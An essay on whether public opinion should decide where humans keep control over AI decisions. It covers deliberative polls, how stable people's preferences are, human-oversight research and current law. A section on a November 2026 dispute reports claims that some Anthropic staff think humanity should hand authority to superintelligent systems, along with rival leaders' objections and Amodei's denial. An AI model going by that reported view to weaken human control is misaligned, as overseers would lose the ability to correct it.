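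Whether this is enough depends on the decision. Someone can judge whether glasses should record strangers without knowing how a model learns, but it is harder to judge a parole score without understanding that it reflects past arrests or convictions, which may depend as much on where the police patrolled as on who committed crimes. A participant who missed that point would not have a well-informed preference, even after learning.

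Some participants also gained experience with AI. In the 2023 forum, the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% before the event to 71.3% after it. In 2025, more than half of participants used a chatbot that answered questions about the briefing materials. Part of the change in opinion may therefore come from trying AI and finding it useful, but the forums' results don't show how much came from this and how much from reading and discussion.

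### Who takes part

A deliberative poll is meant to show what the whole public would think if it were better informed, but it measures the views of a willing minority. For the 2023 forum, YouGov interviewed 4,082 Americans from its panel of volunteers. A third of them, 1,357, were interested in a weekend of online discussion. The organisers invited 968 of these and assigned the other 389 to the control group. Just under 10% of those interviewed, 393 people, took part.

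Chang and colleagues describe the results as generalisable to each country's population, because they weighted the answers to match it on characteristics such as age, gender and education. But this weighting can't correct for interest in AI, and people willing to give up a weekend to talk about chatbots are probably more interested in AI than others of the same age and education. About 60% of participants across the four countries had already used a chatbot, a larger share than in the Swiss survey a few months earlier.

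Dropping out also weakens the comparison with the control group. Of the Americans invited to deliberate, 41% took part, whereas 61% of the controls completed the second survey, which took much less effort. The two groups were alike when the organisers formed them, but the people who remained in each may have differed. As with the free taxi rides, surveying everyone who was invited would fix this. If the people who stayed away in 2023 did not change their views, the American gain of 4.6 points would shrink to about 1.9 across everyone invited.

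That smaller number measures only how an invitation affects opinion. To learn how information would affect people who don't want to attend, organisers would have to persuade more of them to come, for example by paying a random half of the invited people much more than the others. If the reluctant people who came for the money changed their minds as much as the eager ones, it would be safer to generalise the results.

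### Who writes the briefing and who pays

Whoever writes the briefing decides which facts count as relevant. The Norwegian materials might have produced less support if they had opened with a case like Calvin Alexander's than if they had opened with evidence of prejudice on human boards. Both openings could be accurate, and even a careful editor who included both would have to put one first.

As a safeguard, the lab has an advisory committee that checks the materials for balance and supplies many of the experts. Its members are not always outsiders. The Collective Intelligence Project was among the groups that checked the briefing for the forum on agents. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announced that it had joined Stanford, Meta, Microsoft and other companies in convening the public on the subject. Its reasons for wanting public input on AI may differ from a company's, but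 it was a partner in the project whose balance it assessed.

The choice of proposals matters as much as the briefing. All three proposals about recording with AI glasses concerned how the glasses should work, and none was a ban. A participant who thought nobody should wear them in public could only support the strictest option, so some of the 85.5% who wanted full control for the wearer may have preferred no glasses at all.

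Companies have commissioned much of this work. *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, examines projects for Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta, which sells AI glasses, chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. The sponsor doesn't seem to have dictated the results, since participants turned strongly against the most autonomous design and against leaving public use without rules. Sponsorship probably influences which questions people discuss more than how they answer them. A company gains more from learning which controls its customers want than from learning whether the public would rather not have the product.

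The researchers also have a stake. Fishkin and Siu, who lead the Stanford lab, co-wrote the Norwegian paper, so the best experimental evidence comes partly from people who developed the method. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* announced a symposium in July 2026 whose topics included strategies for overcoming obstacles to AI adoption. That topic treats reluctance as an obstacle. This doesn't make the lab's polls biased, but someone who thinks the reluctance is justified would want a person who shares that view on the advisory committee.

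Participants mostly thought the process was fair. In the 2025 forum, 87% rated the event as valuable, and over 90% agreed that everyone had the opportunity to take part in the discussion. But 20% agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The most convincing test of whether briefings sway people would be to run the same poll with two groups, giving one an accurate briefing by supporters of a technology and the other an accurate briefing by its opponents. If both groups reached the same views, the briefing would matter less than critics of these polls fear.

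Public bodies and universities can also organise deliberation without a company. The political scientist Baobao Zhang was part of the research team that ran the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence. In *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, Zhang (2024) calls it the first national public assembly on AI governance. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly independent of national governments as well as AI laboratories.

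Assemblies write recommendations, which makes their results hard to compare with polls. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents each spent at least 25 hours over three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The recommendations can show officials which conditions residents attach to AI, which a rating from 1 to 7 can't. But they don't show whether the residents became more or less accepting of AI, so they neither support nor contradict the Norwegian result.

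### Talking to a chatbot instead

Deliberative polls are slow and expensive, and millions of people already discuss public questions with a language model. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether such conversations change opinions in the same way as deliberative polls. They took 65 proposals from four earlier American deliberative polls. Of these, 34 were about chatbots and came from the 2023 Meta forum, and the rest concerned climate, taxes, benefits and elections.

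The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each participant rated the proposals on one topic, chatted with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed their assigned topic, and the rest discussed travel so that the researchers could rule out an effect of simply using a chatbot. The conversations on the assigned topics lasted about 10 minutes on average.

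About 44% of people in those conversations said the chat had changed their views. Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the chats as it had in the deliberative polls. This was true for both the AI proposals and the political ones, but not among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects.

*DeliberationBench* provides some evidence that the organisers' slant didn't cause the original shifts, because participants who never saw the Stanford materials changed their opinions in similar directions. This evidence is limited, because the models may share a slant with the people who wrote the briefings, and may even have learned from published reports of the polls. A company's chatbot is also hardly a neutral source on how companies should design chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar changes in opinion don't imply that the same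 process produced them.

On a scale from 0 to 10, deliberative polls narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average answers by 0.31, but the chats left it essentially unchanged (+0.03). The overall spread of opinion also shrank in the polls. It grew slightly after the chats, though not reliably more than among people who had talked about travel. Perhaps information is enough to shift the average opinion, but opponents need to hear each other to move closer together. The comparison can't prove this, because a weekend event and a 10-minute chat differ in many ways besides who people talk to.

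### Whether the change lasts

These events measure opinion again soon after the discussion ends. Participants then go back to the same newspapers, friends and colleagues, which may undo the change. In the United States, opinion before discussion fell more between 2023 and 2025 than it rose during either weekend of discussion. Different people took part each year, so this doesn't show that the 2023 participants changed back, but it does show how much opinion can move between events.

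Organisers could check whether changes in opinion last by surveying the deliberators and the controls again a year later. If the gap between the groups had closed, organisers could remind the deliberators of the facts. The gap should reopen if the deliberators had forgotten what they learned. If it didn't, they had probably been responding more to the event itself than to the arguments.

An informed preference can also become outdated even if the person remembers everything they learned. The second Norwegian event took place two months before ChatGPT's release, so what its participants learned may not describe today's AI.

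## How stable the preferences are

The share of people who accept AI making a decision can stay the same while many individuals change their minds. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether AI may decide who gets a loan, and 600 say yes. A month later the pollster asks the same people again, and 150 have switched from yes to no and 150 from no to yes. The total is still 600, so comparing only the totals would show no change, even though 300 people, or 30%, changed their answer.

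Four different things can stay the same, and different rules depend on different ones.

| What stays the same | How to test it | A rule that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answer (test-retest reliability) | Ask the same people the same question twice | A register where patients record, years ahead, whether a human must decide their treatment |
| The level of acceptance | Ask similar samples at different times | A ban on AI-only parole decisions because most voters oppose them |
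| The order of decisions | Ask about several decisions each time | A list of decisions that must keep a human, starting with the least accepted |
| The answer under another wording or default | Change the question at random | A right to choose between a human and an AI, where a form must say what happens to people who tick nothing |

If 80% of voters oppose AI-only parole decisions, thousands can change their minds in both directions and a majority will still support the ban. The register needs each person's answer to be stable, because it may bind a patient for years to a choice made in a passing mood.

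A steady total is also weak evidence that people have views at all. If 1,000 people answered each poll by tossing a coin, between about 470 and 530 would say yes in 19 polls out of 20.

### Asking the same people again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants read about two fictional patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two experiments, participants saw five facts about each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add and the time already spent waiting. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and facts shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The researchers analysed the 52 of 82 recruits who gave at least 300 answers, and 19 of 30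 in the smaller experiment.

Three of the repeated pairs were easy, with over 99% of answers favouring the same patient and individuals almost never departing from their usual choice. The other three divided participants, who departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. In the smaller experiment, people departed from their usual choice 10% of the time on the one truly divisive pair. The paper's abstract gives 18% as the upper end of the range.

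These percentages understate how often two answers by the same person differ. Someone who chooses patient A eight times out of ten departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, but two of those ten answers picked at random would differ 36% of the time. For the divisive pairs, the averages and their spread between people imply that two answers by the same person differ about one time in five.

Carelessness doesn't explain much of this inconsistency. Participants took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones (for one pair, 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). A window asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They were least consistent when the priorities estimated from all their other choices gave the two patients nearly equal ratings.

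Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and used it to predict their choice for every possible pair. In the larger experiment, two models of the same person from sessions on different days made the same prediction for 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement comes from the method, because 60 choices are too few to determine a model precisely. Even models of a simulated participant who always applied the same rule agreed on only 89% of pairs.

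*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by largely the same team, found much the same. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Every session included the same six pairs of patients twice, with eight facts about each patient. Participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when some facts favoured one patient and some the other. The study began with 1,410 people, and those who dropped out or failed an attention check may have been less consistent.

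These questions were all about which patient should get a kidney, not who should make that decision. Someone who can't choose between two patients may still be sure that a doctor must make the choice. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, and they had to pick a patient even if they saw no difference.

Answers about AI are probably also more stable on easy questions than on close ones. Fewer than one in ten Americans in the Rutgers survey would let AI decide on parole unsupervised, and many of the others probably give the same answer each time they are asked. People are likely to waver more over uses like hospital triage or share trading, which Americans rate near the middle of the scale. But an average near the middle can come from firm supporters and firm opponents, so some people may not waver even on these uses.

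### Retesting the choice between a human and an AI

Studies that ask the same people twice whether a human or an AI should make a decision are hard to find, and there may be none. The closest one asked people whom they would talk to about personal issues. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI to study 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human, and they could say yes to both. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

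Shi and colleagues report totals, but their test statistic shows roughly how many individuals changed. Count each person's change as +1 for moving to AI, −1 for moving away and 0 for no change. The average change is 0.065, and the reported *t* of 3.88 is that average divided by its standard error, so:

standard deviation of the changes = 0.065 × √981 ÷ 3.88 ≈ 0.525

share of people who changed = 0.525² + 0.065² ≈ 0.28

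The second line holds because each squared change is 1 for people who moved and 0 for everyone else. About 28% of participants therefore gave a different answer after four weeks, close to the 30% in the loan example. Roughly 17% moved to AI and 11% moved away, so the total choosing AI rose by only 6.5 points. The same calculation for choosing a human gives about 23%.

The figure overstates how much people's answers normally vary, because the month of conversations changed some people's preferences. Researchers assigned participants to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the personal group and fell by 1.2 in the impersonal one. The 11% who moved away from AI went against the general trend. Some may have found the chats disappointing, and others may just have answered differently that day.

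Firm moral attitudes may last longer than preferences of this kind. De Mello and colleagues found that such attitudes still predicted people's use of AI more than a year later. This shows that differences between people last, but many of them could still change their answer about a particular decision.

### Accuracy, cost, speed and the default

The survey behind the Brookings article, in which 52.2% chose an algorithm, measured how much the choice between a human and an algorithm depends on the details of each. In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch gave 3,971 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, one of four imagined situations: a gift card from a coffee shop, a disputed traffic fine, a bank loan or a place in a clinical trial. The software randomly assigned each respondent a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker. Respondents then read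 how often the human and the algorithm made mistakes (often, rarely or unknown), what each would cost or pay, and how fast each was, and chose whether to keep their decision-maker or switch.

The 52.2% is weak evidence of what the public prefers, because the algorithm was cheaper or more generous for half the respondents, faster for half, and never slower or more expensive. A survey that gave the human those advantages would have produced a different total.

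The results are more useful for comparing one detail with another. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds of choosing the algorithm (the share choosing the algorithm divided by the share choosing the human).

| Change | Odds of choosing the algorithm multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The algorithm makes few mistakes instead of many | 4.1 |
| The human makes many mistakes instead of few | 3.6 |
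| The respondent starts with the algorithm instead of the human | 2.8 |
| The algorithm costs less or pays more | 2.6 |
| The algorithm is faster | 1.6 |
| The decision-maker also sees private information | 1.1 (could be chance) |

When error rates were unknown and cost and speed were equal, 65% of respondents chose the human over the algorithm. Bambauer and Risch write that 65% chose the algorithm once it was faster or cheaper, but their odds ratios suggest that it had to be both. The algorithm's initial 35% share corresponds to odds of 0.54. Multiplying those odds by 1.6 for speed gives a share of about 46%, multiplying by 2.6 for cost gives 58%, and applying both gives 68%. Either way, modest improvements in what the algorithm offered were enough to remove the two-thirds preference for humans.

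Some respondents gave up accuracy for money. When the algorithm made many mistakes and the human few, 17% still chose the algorithm at equal cost, and 34% chose it when it offered better terms. The better terms applied only if the decision went the respondent's way, so these people accepted a higher risk of a wrong verdict for a chance at a traffic fine of $200 instead of $300.

The default affected answers about as much as cost did, although it had no bearing on the quality of the decision. Of the respondents who started with the algorithm, 62% kept it, while 42% of those who started with the human switched to the algorithm. The starting option was assigned at random, so the default caused the 20-point gap. If nobody switched just to be contrary, about 42% would have chosen the algorithm from either starting point, 38% would have chosen the human, and 20% would have kept whichever they were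 given.

The study's design may have strengthened people's tendency to keep the decision-maker they were given. As an attention check, the researchers asked respondents which decision-maker they had been assigned, then immediately asked whether they wanted to keep it. The study also had no group without a default, so it doesn't show what respondents would have chosen without one. The tendency was weaker when the difference in quality was obvious. When the human made many mistakes and the algorithm few, 72% of those who started with the human switched.

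A default would matter in any system that lets people choose who judges them. If Louisiana let prisoners choose between the score and the parole board, some would probably go with the default just because it was the default. The effect might be smaller than 20 points, because prisoners would have much more reason than survey respondents to look into the alternatives.

### What the question calls the human and the machine

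The name given to the machine seems to matter less than the default. Zehnle and colleagues pooled consumer experiments and found about as much aversion to a "system" as to an "algorithm", but those studies used different tasks, and a fair test would change only the name. In one set of paid experiments, people did use an algorithm more when it was labelled "learning". Baumann and colleagues gave all their Swiss respondents the same definition of AI, and they suggest that future studies vary it to see how much it affects the answers.

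The description of the human may matter more. In the three shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants chose whether to talk about an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, and between 63% and 76% chose the AI. In the month-long study, where the question didn't say who the human was, only 25% chose AI and 82% chose a human. The topics and the form of the question also differed, but Shi and colleagues suggest that people who read "a human" may have thought of a friend or a therapist, while people who read "another participant" thought of a stranger. Respondents to a poll that offers "a human judge" may also imagine different people, such as a patient judge who has read the whole file or one rushing through a heavy caseload.

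Preferences also depend on whether people see both options together. In the consumer experiments, aversion was about twice as strong when the same people judged the human and the AI as when different people judged each. Yet in Bigman and Gray's surgery scenario, seeing both together led most people to choose the machine with the better record. Comparison probably draws attention to whatever differs most between the options. In many consumer studies that is the fact that one option is human, whereas in the surgery scenario it was a gap of 20 percentage points in the success rate.

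A percentage from one poll therefore describes one offer, as the gap between YouGov's and Rutgers' figures on loans also suggests.

### The level moves and the order mostly holds

Acceptance fell in Switzerland between 2022 and 2023 and rose among the Norwegians who deliberated in 2022. Yet prisoner release in Switzerland and parole in Norway stayed among the least accepted decisions. Two medical decisions in the Swiss data show how acceptance can change while the ranking stays much the same. The table gives the average ratings that Baumann and colleagues report for each decision, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gap calculated from those ratings.

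| Group | Diagnosis, 2022 | Ending a therapy, 2022 | Gap | Diagnosis, 2023 | Ending a therapy, 2023 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.57 | 2.13 | 0.44 | 2.32 | 1.83 | 0.49 |
| Men | 2.94 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 2.80 | 2.07 | 0.73 |
| German speakers | 2.76 | 2.17 | 0.59 | 2.63 | 2.03 | 0.60 |
| French speakers | 2.75 | 2.11 | 0.64 | 2.33 | 1.68 | 0.65 |

French speakers' ratings fell by more than 0.4 for both decisions, and the gap between the ratings changed by 0.01. Whatever made people more sceptical seems to have lowered both ratings about equally. That is less surprising for two medical decisions than for a diagnosis and a loan, since bad news about AI in hospitals would lower both medical ratings.

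In Norway, the gap between decisions also stayed about the same, but ratings rose instead of falling. Before the event, deliberators rated AI for parole decisions 0.70 points below AI for settling refugees. Afterwards the gap was 0.73 points, although both ratings had risen by about 0.9.

Deliberators rated the other two Norwegian uses about equally. Sick-leave meetings started 0.04 points above refugee settlement and ended 0.05 points below it, but each average of 118 answers has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the change in order means little. The control group rated refugee settlement higher both times.

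The Swiss survey is stronger evidence for a fixed order than the Norwegian poll. The Norwegian poll covered only three uses, so parole would have come last again one time in three even if the second ranking had been random. The Swiss survey covered seven decisions, and prisoner release, ending a therapy and hiring were the bottom three in both years. A random second ranking would put the same three at the bottom only one time in 35.

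The order within that bottom group is less dependable. Hiring was the only decision for which the share of Swiss respondents who wanted AI to decide under human oversight had risen by 2023, from 17.7% to 20.1%. The share of French speakers who wanted a human alone to decide nearly doubled for ending a therapy but stayed flat for hiring. Lawmakers could safely use these surveys to justify treating prisoner release more strictly than the detection of fake news, but not to rank hiring against ending a therapy.

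The order in which people rank decisions seems stable as long as researchers keep asking the same question, but changing the question can disturb it much more than the passage of time does. Bambauer and Risch found the most support for the algorithm in loan decisions (58%), statistically level with the gift card. Germans, however, rated AI deciding on an important loan much closer to AI in the courts than to AI diagnosis. In Bambauer and Risch's pilot, respondents were not reliably keener on a human for a criminal charge than for a traffic offence, whereas the Americans whom Eriksson and colleagues surveyed found AI sentencing far less acceptable than automatic traffic tickets. Bambauer and Risch's respondents chose between two decision-makers for their own case, while those in the Eriksson survey rated a practice that had no human review.

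### Noise, invention or learning

People whose answers change may have a settled view but express it unreliably, because they misread the question or their view is borderline. They may have had no view until asked, then formed one from whatever information was at hand. Or they may have learned something and changed their minds.

Two surveys of the same people can't distinguish real changes of mind from random answers. In the loan example, the figures fit 300 people who each changed their mind once, for good reasons. They also fit a public in which 300 people always say yes, 100 always say no, and 600 answer as if by tossing a coin. On average, 300 of those 600 say yes in each survey, bringing the total who say yes to 600, and 150 people switch in each direction between surveys.

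A third survey would show whether the 300 people who changed their answers had learned something or were answering at random. Most would keep their new answer in the first case, and about half would return to their original one in the second.

The kidney studies, which had three or more sessions, suggest that people's answers changed partly through random noise and partly because their priorities moved. People wavered most over close calls. Noise would produce this pattern, because small random variation changes an answer only when the two options are nearly equal, even though Keswani and colleagues take it as a sign that the changes are not just noise. Better evidence that priorities really moved is that models of a person's choices agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

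Keswani and colleagues also divided participants into four groups by how steady their answers and their priorities were. The steadiest group, 147 people, relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them. They may have been working out their views as they made choices, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have been getting tired, which would make the earlier answers better. In the least steady group, 153 people, the weight participants gave to different facts kept shifting from session to session. The researchers split the groups at the median, so the group sizes don't show how many people are unsteady in general.

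The clearest sign that people put their answers together on the spot is the effect of the default in Bambauer and Risch's survey. Someone with a settled view about who should judge their traffic case would not give it up because a computer had first picked the other option, yet at least a fifth of respondents did something like that. Their answers weren't arbitrary, though, since they changed sensibly with accuracy, cost and speed. People can have lasting values, such as wanting a correct verdict, and still go with the default on a question they have never considered when those values don't decide it.

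Other changes look like learning. In the two experiments where Shi and colleagues assigned partners at random, participants who had just talked to a person for five minutes rated human listeners much less judgmental than they had expected. The share of this group choosing AI fell from 62% before the conversation to 46% for the next time, while among those who had talked to an AI it hardly moved (68% before, 70% after). The gap between the groups therefore came mostly from people who found that talking to a stranger was better than they had feared. The second question was about a future experience, and they answered it straight after the conversation, so the effect may not have lasted.

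Random error can't explain the changes in the level of acceptance. Errors in opposite directions nearly cancel out across the 1,500 or so people in each Swiss survey, and in Norway the deliberators' ratings rose while the control group's barely moved. People's views did change in both countries, but the change may have been in how they pictured the AI rather than in their values.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, can't show why a person's preferences changed, so researchers also need to ask for reasons. For example, someone who accepted AI in lending last month but now rejects it, citing a neighbour's unexplained refusal, has learned something. If they give the same reasons both times but reach opposite answers, they were probably close to undecided.

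## Whether preferences should decide where humans stay in control

Polls about AI and parole describe what people want. A lawmaker who cites them in support of a rule needs an argument that leads from there to what the law should require. With every step written out, it looks like this:

1. Most people reject AI making certain decisions, such as who gets parole.
2. Their rejection is stable and informed.
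3. Rules about who decides should follow stable, informed preferences.
4. Requiring a human gives people what they wanted.
5. So those decisions should keep a human in control.

American polls support the first premise for parole, criminal sentences and weapons. The second is only partly true, because people's ranking of decisions has been more stable than their level of acceptance, and most respondents have never heard the case for each side. Even if better surveys removed these doubts, the argument would still need a moral claim about how much preferences should count and a factual claim about what happens when the law puts a person in charge.

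### Should rules follow preferences?

Most people who answer a poll about parole will never face a parole board, so those who want a human to decide are mostly expressing a preference about somebody else's parole. This is closer to a town voting to refuse blood transfusions for everyone than to an adult refusing one for herself on religious grounds. The town's belief might be just as sincere, but its vote would put other people at risk, whereas the adult risks her own life.

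Asking only prisoners would not solve this, because future victims also have a stake, and each side would favour whichever decision-maker seemed likelier to rule its way. It would be fairer to ask people to pick a rule without knowing whether they will be the prisoner, the victim or the taxpayer. General opinion is somewhat closer to what people would choose that way than either side's opinion is, which is a reason to count it, though few respondents seriously imagine themselves in prison.

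Keeping humans in control may also lead to more deaths among the people who bear the risk. Suppose that among 100,000 emergency patients, nurses overlook 300 urgent cases and an AI would overlook 200. Requiring nurses to decide means 100 more missed cases, and if one in ten of those patients dies, that is ten more deaths. Societies do accept some deaths for the sake of other values, for example when they allow cars to travel at speeds that can kill. But drivers know that faster roads are more dangerous, while most polls on AI don't mention the harm that keeping humans in control could cause. In Bigman and Gray's surgery scenario, most people chose the machine once they knew how much more often it succeeded. Preferences stated without such information are therefore a poor guide to what people would want if they had it.

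Rights are a different kind of limit. If prisoners have a right to a hearing before a person, it would stand even if 90% of the public were happy to leave parole to software. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the European rules back to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The argument for that law did not depend on a survey. Rights can also count against human control. A prisoner may have a right not to stay locked up because of an avoidable mistake, and a public preference for human boards would not cancel it. Still, people who agree that prisoners deserve a fair hearing disagree about whether an AI could give one, and a legislature that answers to voters has a better claim to settle that than the company selling the software.

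A policy may also shape the preferences that are used to justify it. Suppose a benefits office replaces its caseworkers with an AI. Five years later the caseworkers have other jobs, newer claimants have never met one, and anyone who wants a human waits two hours on the phone. A survey finds that 70% accept the system, and the minister cites it as a reason to extend the system to other offices. But claimants were comparing the AI with what little remained of the human service. In Bambauer and Risch's experiment, some people kept whichever decision-maker they started with, which suggests that this could happen. It isn't inevitable, since Swiss acceptance fell while AI was spreading. A ban could also shape opinion, by preventing people from seeing an AI do the job well. Surveys are most useful when people can still choose between a human service and an AI service that both work.

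Defenders of the premise can reply that all this concerns results, but their point is about authority. A panel of experts might pick better governments than voters do, but hardly anyone would let it choose them. On this view, people should have a say in who makes the decisions of courts and parole boards because they have to live under them. This reply is convincing where officials use force against a person, as in sentencing, asylum and parole, but much weaker for a decision like choosing a taxi route.

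But democratic consent normally comes through elections and legislatures, whose decisions can contradict the polls. Hardly anyone in the Rutgers survey would let AI decide parole alone, yet Louisiana's elected legislators allowed a score to end a prisoner's bid for release. Voters may never have heard of that law, but the same is true of most laws. The poll gives legislators a reason to reconsider the law and opponents something to campaign with, but it doesn't make the law illegitimate.

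People's preferences should influence where humans stay in control, but they shouldn't decide it alone. They should count most where officials exercise power over people, and less where accuracy is easy to measure and mistakes harm someone other than the person who holds the preference.

### What AI company leaders said in November 2026

The heads of AI companies argued in public over the same conflict between better results and self-government. The argument began with a news report, and what they said was milder than the coverage.

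In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) reported on views inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others reason that once AI has proved more reliable than people at averting disasters, keeping humans in charge makes no sense and may even be wrong.

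In a February interview with *The New York Times*, Amodei said of decisions on which lives or safety depend that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that people would often prefer to keep control, even at the price of deciding less well.

Leaders at two of Anthropic's rivals have spoken against handing control to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek article, reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither named Anthropic, but Mills presented such remarks as aimed at Amodei's worldview.

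Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI, and that neither efficiency nor security was worth giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that Amodei said AI should not take over governing, but that more autonomy is "clearly desirable in many cases" for tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying that they repeat slogans about human control without building anything different.

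Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that the post did not address Amodei's previous remarks, though according to Castro the post did point to essays and interviews in which Amodei had argued for democratic oversight. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei. But the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that the companies are racing to build machines that replace people and that "No one voted for this".

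Wang, Altman and Amodei all publicly oppose handing society over to AI. The harder cases lie between governing and completing a task. Estimating whether a prisoner will reoffend looks like a task that software could finish alone, but refusing him release is an act of government. Neither Amodei's distinction nor the rivals' slogans settle whether parole counts as a task or as governing. Appealing to democratic processes doesn't settle it either, because a democratic process produced Louisiana's rule.

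### Does a human requirement deliver?

People who ask for a human may want somebody to catch the machine's mistakes, answer for the result, or just listen. A law can require a person in the process without ensuring that the person does any of these things.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded from research on how people work with algorithms that people generally can't provide the oversight required. The policies can also do harm, because an agency that adopts a faulty algorithm can point to the human as the safeguard and shift the blame when something goes wrong.

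Later studies show overseers failing in different ways. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. The participants were recruited online and no real job was at stake, so professional recruiters might resist the AI's bias more.

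Other overseers interfere too much. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Reviewers can also lose their skill once a machine does most of the work, which makes them a poor safeguard. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that after Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of the procedures they still did without it, down from 28.4%. The study had no control group, so some other change at the clinics may explain the drop.

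The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a human reviewer to improve on its decisions. In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects a mistake or creates one. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, review improves accuracy only when more than half of the overrides fall on cases the AI got wrong. When the AI errs in 10% of cases, random overrides would create nine mistakes for each one they fixed, so the reviewer has to find cases where the AI is more than five times as likely to be wrong as usual. When it errs in 2%, the figure is 25 times.

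Effective review is possible, since the best tenth of the judges managed it. A reviewer is most likely to succeed when she has information that the AI lacks. For example, a board member can see that a prisoner is nearly blind when his score doesn't reflect it. She also needs time, the authority to overrule the AI without being penalised, and a habit of writing down her own view before she sees the AI's. Agencies can test whether her review works by mixing files with known mistakes into the real ones and counting how many she catches. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Green would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

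How much this evidence weakens the premise depends on why people wanted a human. It weakens it seriously for those who wanted fewer mistakes. Others object on principle, because they want the person who answers for a decision to have made it. An official can satisfy them by reading the file, listening and deciding, even if she is no more accurate than the software, but not by signing whatever it recommends.

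### What current law requires

| Law | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | A human must take a meaningful part in decisions with serious effects, unless a contract, a law or explicit consent permits full automation | Since May 2018 |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to monitor a high-risk system, override it and stop it | From December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
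| UK: Articles 22A to 22D of its GDPR | Organisations may automate significant decisions, with safeguards, unless they use sensitive data such as health records | Since February 5, 2026 |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | A business must offer human review after an adverse decision, on request and as far as commercially reasonable | From January 1, 2027 |
| California: privacy rules | Businesses must let people opt out of automated decisions | From January 1, 2027 |

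The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the strictest of these as written. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. European data protection authorities read it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, and they say in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to companies that calculate credit scores, when the lender "draws strongly" on the score. When a contract or consent permits full automation, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

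Enforcement can be slow. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's software suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. The Dutch regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, objected that a computer had made such serious decisions "on its own" and said that a human should have reviewed them first. The regulator announced the fine in August 2026 for practices between 2018 and 2022, and Uber said it would appeal.

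Article 22 may change. Rijo notes that the European Commission has tried to replace the interpretation of it as a prohibition. White reported on October 22, 2026, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that national governments had agreed on their position on a wider package of GDPR amendments and were heading into final negotiations.

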